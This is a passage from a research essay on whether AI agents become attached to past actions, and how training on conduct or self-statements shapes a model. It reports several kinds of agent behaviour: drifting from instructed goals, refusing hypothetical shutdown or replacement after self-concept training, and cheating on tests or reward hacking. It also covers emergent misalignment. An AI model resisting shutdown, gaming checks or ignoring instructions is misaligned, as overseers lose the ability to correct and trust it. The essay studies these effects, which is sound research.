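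Reversing the instructions also makes the agent appear to have disobeyed them for nearly four years. When it reasoned first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed this and wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It accepted the record as its own and immediately decided to sell everything, which shows that a model can take responsibility for past work without defending it.

### Right purchases, wrong holdings

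The most puzzling result came when newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini. It had spent a temporary phase of 32 quarters buying low-emission stocks, as instructed, and ten more quarters in which it should have been pursuing profit. Most of the newer models recognized that the goal was now profit and invested each quarter's new money accordingly. But they kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, although they were instructed to reinvest everything they held.

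In one transcript, from an ordinary run with a temporary goal, Qwen3-235B called two of its old stocks severe underperformers and "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Its low rating of the stocks suggests that it didn't keep them out of attachment to past investments, so the IKEA effect is a poor description of what happened.

Unclear instructions can also contribute to drift. Menon and colleagues tested this in the takeover under outside pressure by comparing prompts with and without a line saying that the goal applied to existing holdings. GPT-5-mini drifted somewhat without the line and not at all with it. The line made little difference for most other models.

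### Four readings of the same behavior

An agent that keeps acting as it did before could be copying a pattern, inferring what the user wants, inferring what it wants itself, or acting on a commitment. The trading results partly fit each explanation.

Copying is the explanation with the most direct support. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and cites earlier work in which a sentence became more likely the more often it had already appeared. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled an agent repeating its own earlier mistakes. Nobody wants those mistakes repeated, so the user's wishes and the agent's own values are unlikely explanations. But copying alone would also have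 kept the models buying environmental stocks, and most of the newer ones stopped. Copying could still explain why they didn't sell, if the record contained few sales.

An agent might instead conclude that the user approves of what it has been doing. In the original trading task, management sent the agent a message about once every five quarters, partly to show that it was paying attention and would speak up if it wanted a change, so thirty quarters without a correction are some evidence of approval. Agents do draw conclusions about users from stored text, sometimes too readily. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or a concern with cost, in tasks where the trait was irrelevant. The models chose worse tool settings 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

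One result counts against deference to the user as the main cause of drift. When Menon and colleagues had a user openly contradict the original instructions, Qwen3-235B stuck to those instructions more often than any model except the two from OpenAI. Yet it readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. This is only moderate evidence, because an agent can respond differently to an open order than to a long silence.

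The third reading applies Bem's theory to an agent, which reads that it has bought green stocks for years and concludes that it cares about emissions. This requires the agent to treat the record as its own. Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, tested something close to this with Gemma 3 12B, which played a bank's silver trader in a simulation based on court records. Another bank kept asking it to help move the price. In some runs, the conversation included messages that a human trader had written, presented as the agent's own.

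| Inherited messages | Agreed in words | Traded as asked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 12% |
| First message only | 13% | 10% |
| First 15 messages | 39% | 17% |
| All 45 messages | 36% | 12% |

The borrowed history made the agent more agreeable in conversation but didn't reliably change its trades. If Gemma had concluded from the messages that it was a willing partner, it should have traded like one. It more likely copied the tone of the earlier messages.

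In a second test, Margolin rewrote the agent's earlier replies, left its trades alone, and measured how likely the model was to trade as asked next. Replacing its refusals with real replies from runs in which it had complied raised the probability by 3.5 percentage points. Replacing every reply with a scripted agreement raised it by 14.6 points. Margolin takes this to suggest that agreement matters when it is in the agent's own voice but not when it comes from a human trader. That may be so, but the scripted replies had the larger effect, and the model hadn't written those either. There were also more of them, and they were presumably more explicit. The two tests also used different measures, actual trades in the first and probabilities in the second.

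Commitment is the hardest of the four to establish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit after the reversal and chose sensibly from a new list of stocks each quarter. A committed agent would do this, but so would an agent that hadn't noticed the new instructions. On Bratman's account, commitment means not reconsidering without a reason, and an agent that overlooks the reason hasn't shown that it is committed.

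### Controls that separate them

Several changes to the experiment would help distinguish the four readings, which predict different results. Most entries after the first row are untested predictions.

| Change | Copying | Inference about the user | Inference about oneself | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace past actions with nonsense | Agent copies the nonsense | No effect | No effect | No effect |
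| Credit the same record to another agent working for the same user | Little change | Little change | Agent follows it less | Agent follows it less |
| Have the user restate the original goal | Agent may still follow the record | Agent returns to the goal | Agent may still follow the record | Agent reconsiders |
| Block the usual next step | Agent repeats it or stalls | Agent finds another way | Agent finds another way | Agent finds another way |
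| Offer an optional task that would end the project | No clear prediction | Depends on what the user seems to prefer | Agent may accept | Agent declines without a good reason to reconsider |

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses a version of the second control for moral dilemmas. The researchers plant a position and describe it as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. They then argue against the position and measure how much of the model's preference for it remains. Changing the label may not be enough for agents, since models rating code responded more to whose turn the code appeared in than to a named author. A careful test would vary both the turn and the label, for instance by leaving the record in the agent's own turn and adding a note that a different agent had produced it.

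Offering the agent an optional task is the best way to distinguish a commitment from a belief about itself, because only an agent that intends to finish the flood report has a reason to turn down work that would keep it from doing so. The researcher would have to make clear that the manager has no preference, or the agent's choice might only reflect a guess about what the manager wants.

### Agents with months of memory

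The trading agents worked within a single conversation. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with no assigned task and with memories that lasted between sessions. Each agent could rewrite the files describing its character and policies, and it read them each time it started up. The first agent named itself sami and rewrote its description around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The agents also developed different interests and adjusted their strategies, for example by moving from mass posting to writing they thought only they could produce.

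If an agent can become attached to a project through its notes, a setup like this is a good place to look for that attachment. But the agents would "die" if their budget ran out, and Masumori and colleagues had removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. They also kept changing the software, often at the agents' request, and had no comparison group. They present the project as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. It shows that notes can keep a character and its plans going for weeks, but not whether an agent would care less about the same plans if it read in its notes that another agent had made them.

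Reports from ordinary work describe agents that persist too stubbornly with earlier efforts, though without evident pride in them. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used agents to write proofs about xv6, a small operating system. Once an agent had made a bad assumption about the goal or the proof, the researchers found it hard to get the agent to finish the task, and often couldn't tell why it was stuck. They didn't test whether an agent would give up the same assumption more easily if someone else had introduced it.

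To fix this, the researchers had the agent write up the state of the project, then started a new agent from that document and the project's other notes. The new agent can't copy the old conversation, but it can still inherit the assumption from the write-up, so the researchers read the document themselves and ask the new agent to explain the project's problems and its plan.

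## Training a model on conduct and on statements about itself

An agent that resumes a project by reading its log loses the project if someone deletes the log. Training can have a more lasting effect because it changes the weights used in every later conversation. If a developer fine-tuned a model on a month of transcripts from the flood report, the model might favor the report in a new session without reading any file, and nothing in its context would show where the preference came from.

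In most of the relevant studies, researchers collect replies and adjust the model's weights until it is more likely to produce them. The model need not have done anything the replies describe, so this training is more like drilling an actor in a part than giving someone a month of work.

### Reactions that imply a belief

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training a model on brief reactions also teaches it the belief behind them. It starts from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a single belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts, copes, remembers and explains events.

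Researchers had GPT-4o write reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. For each belief, they trained a separate version of each of ten open-weight models (models anyone can download and modify) on about 340 reactions. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

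The test was a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. Wu and colleagues took the model's choice to be the reply with the highest average probability per token. They focused on five kinds of question that the training had not covered, including how one copes and what one remembers. Before training, the models chose each belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average, which is chance. Training on a belief made them choose its reply more often, by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points depending on the model.

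Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain this, because training on neutral reactions to the same events had no such effect. A general shift towards gloom or cheerfulness doesn't explain it either, because that should have split the choices equally among the three beliefs of the same kind, at 33.3% each. The trained belief received 46.4% to 51.9% of them. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable". Clinicians also often confused those two beliefs.

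The training also changed how the models behaved on unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, the one trained to feel incapable was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to pick "I don't know" as the one trained to feel capable. It was also 9.2 to 13.9 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong. An agent could give up on a flood report sooner because of how its developers trained it to talk about itself, even if it rated the report as highly as before.

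Wu and colleagues made a comparison that bears on authorship, presenting the same sentences in four ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. The model's own replies had the largest effect, but three quarters of it remained when the thoughts were Sam's. The word "I" can't explain the difference, because the first-person record had less effect than the report about Sam.

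"Belief" may be the wrong word for what the models learned. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favored the trained belief in particular. Much of the change may therefore be a preference for certain kinds of sentence, whatever the situation. Such a preference wouldn't easily explain the answers to factual questions, though.

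Describing the belief in a prompt, without changing the weights, reproduced the behavioral effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. But the trained versions kept 44% to 88% of their shift on the questionnaire when given a standard assistant prompt or no prompt.

### Statements about what the model is

Bem's theory describes how conduct shapes self-description. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied the opposite direction by training models on statements about themselves and then examining the models' choices.

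Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on statements that "I" refers to the model's weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They used 1,200 short dialogues for each of these self-concepts. The dialogues also specified what would count as the same self and what would end it. For example, a model that "is" its weights ends when no copy of them exists. Hao and Ho used another model to check that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

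They then told the model that a maintainer had proposed ending one of the five things, which would not affect the model's performance, and asked whether to approve. In another scenario, the model ranked what to carry over to a new deployment. The table shows changes in percentage points from the untrained models, averaged over the five.

| What "I" refers to | Change in refusing to end it | Change in ranking it first | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
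|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +74 | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | +45 | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | +55 | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | +46 | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | +4 | 84% | 13% |
| No training | | | 47% | 58% |

Refusals became less common in 14 of the 20 comparisons in which a trained model judged a proposal to end something other than its "self", so training did not make the models more protective of everything. Models trained to identify with their family were 17 to 35 points less likely to protect each of the other four things.

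The last two columns make it less likely that models ranked their weights first just because they had seen the word "weights" in 1,200 dialogues. These columns come from a scenario in which the maintainer would shut down the model, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement. Models that identified with their weights usually agreed if the replacement had the same weights, and usually refused if it didn't. Models that identified with the running process refused in both cases, since that process would end either way. These answers follow the definitions more closely than we would expect from familiarity with the word alone.

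Hao and Ho argue that the protective behavior can't have come from the training data, because they had removed all preferences from it. But the phrase "you end when" isn't neutral. Stories and everyday conversation are full of characters who resist their own end, so the model may only have learned from the new statements what to apply that pattern to. The scenarios were also hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained each version only once.

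Of the five, the goal is the closest to a project, but refusals to replace it rose by only 8 points. The rise may be small because the untrained models already refused often. The dialogues also described the model as being its objective, whatever that might be, so they did not attach the model to any particular piece of work.

### Whether a model knows its own tendencies

Bem held that when people's inner cues are weak, they are in the same position as an outside observer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested a similar idea by asking twelve models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

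Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. A difference this small is about what one would expect if models were describing AI assistants in general. Asking models about "you" mostly made their answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

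Giving a model its own results from other parts of an evaluation raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. This fits Bem's claim quite well, since someone with weak inner cues should have no advantage over an observer who has seen the same behavior.

But without the record, a model has to rely on what training taught it about assistants. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that after four trillion tokens of training, the small model OLMo 2 1B had a near-zero probability of producing a standard denial of experience beginning "As an AI language model, I don't have". Fine-tuning then made that denial about 200 times as likely. The model learned this self-description from its developers' examples, not from observing its own behavior.

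Some models describe their tendencies correctly without a record of their choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. In another 2025 study, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to give randomly chosen weights to the features of options. The models could report those weights without seeing any of their own choices. If these reports draw on something inside the model, its inner cues are strong, and Bem's theory does not apply.

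These results are compatible with the 0.02 advantage, because a single strong, newly trained tendency is probably easier to report than ordinary behavior across many situations. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced such self-descriptions with only a rank-1 adapter, about the simplest weight adjustment researchers use. One such adjustment might make both risky choices and the word "risky" more likely, without the model inspecting itself.

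A model's description of itself can also fail to match its conduct. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports on versions of GPT-4.1 that were fine-tuned to be harmful and then trained to behave well again. Afterwards, some smaller versions rated themselves as less harmful, but their answers were still more harmful than those ratings implied. A model that inferred its character from its conduct should have rated itself more accurately.

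Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models, using records of how often each had answered yes to various kinds of question. Training made the models much better at predicting those answers, but it also changed the answers. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85), so it was partly describing itself as it was before training. For Llama 3.3 70B, the published correlation was weaker with the old behavior (0.74) than with the new (0.93). Its behavior may have moved towards its self-description, but they did not test this.

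Training Llama to predict features of its next reply raised its accuracy on that task from 45.8% to 73.6%, but barely changed the correlation between its general self-reports and its behavior, which went from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Supplying an outside reason for bad conduct

Training a model on one kind of conduct can change how it behaves in other situations. Betley and colleagues also found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became more likely to express hostility to humanity in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

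Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe a way to limit it. Researchers add an instruction asking for the bad conduct to the training examples, then remove the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples greatly reduced the wider misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow behavior. A placebo instruction that described a model writing code but didn't mention errors had no such effect.

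Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed one visible test but failed otherwise. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later cheated less on prompts that didn't ask for them. Unrelated instructions in the training prompts worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by "explaining away" the apparent malice in the training examples. Bayes' rule shows how that could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of possible assistants are malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code unasked with probability 0.5, and a decent one with probability 0.005:

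P(malicious | unasked) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.50

If a user asks for insecure code, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8:

P(malicious | asked) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 0.01

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares training a model to teaching a child. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a similar case at Anthropic, the company he runs. He writes that after Claude cheated in training despite instructions not to, it "decided it must be a 'bad person'" and behaved destructively elsewhere. Instructions that permitted the cheating stopped the destructive behavior, which Amodei attributes to preserving the model's "self-identity" as good. The effect of the new instructions doesn't establish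 that interpretation.

One could extend the analogy to the $20 that gave Festinger and Carlsmith's students an outside reason for praising a dull task. It is only an analogy, since training adjusts a model's weights whether or not anything in the model considers reasons. The results also differ in one respect. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more bad conduct before training generally gave better protection (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases). If people infer their motives in the same way, the rewards that influence them most should most reduce their later interest. But Williams, in *Reinforcement, behaviour constraint, and the overjustification effect*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that they suggested the opposite.

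A member of Wichers's project, commenting on *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, proposed an explanation that doesn't involve excuses. The instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen the bad character. Another explanation is that the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees a similar instruction. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* attributes part of the published effect to this, though how much seems to depend on the setup. Tan and colleagues' own results give this some support, because telling a trained model "You write insecure code" could bring the wider misalignment back.

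### Training on a project

None of these studies trained a model on long work on a project and then measured the model's attachment to it, and no such study seems to exist as of December 2026. Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions, Hao and Ho on definitions, and the inoculation researchers mostly on short answers and programs.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to doing the work, because the model produces its own outputs and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated game against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray the opponent and then made more selfish choices in other tasks. Because the training rewarded selfishness directly, the experiment can't show whether having acted selfishly had any effect apart from the reward.

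To test for attachment, researchers could choose two equally good reports that require the same skills, then train one copy of a model on a month of transcripts of work on the first report and another copy on a month of transcripts of work on the second. In a new conversation without notes, both copies would rate the reports and choose which to continue. Each copy would serve as the other's control, so differences in quality would cancel out. The transcripts should contain no praise for the report, or the model might only be repeating that praise.

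A third copy could learn from the same transcripts presented as another agent's work, as Wu and colleagues did with Sam's thoughts. If it favored the report just as strongly, familiarity with the text could explain the preference. A fourth could learn from transcripts in which a manager orders every step. If conduct in the training data serves as evidence of what the assistant values, this copy should show a weaker preference, because an assistant with no interest in flood defenses would have done the same work when ordered to.
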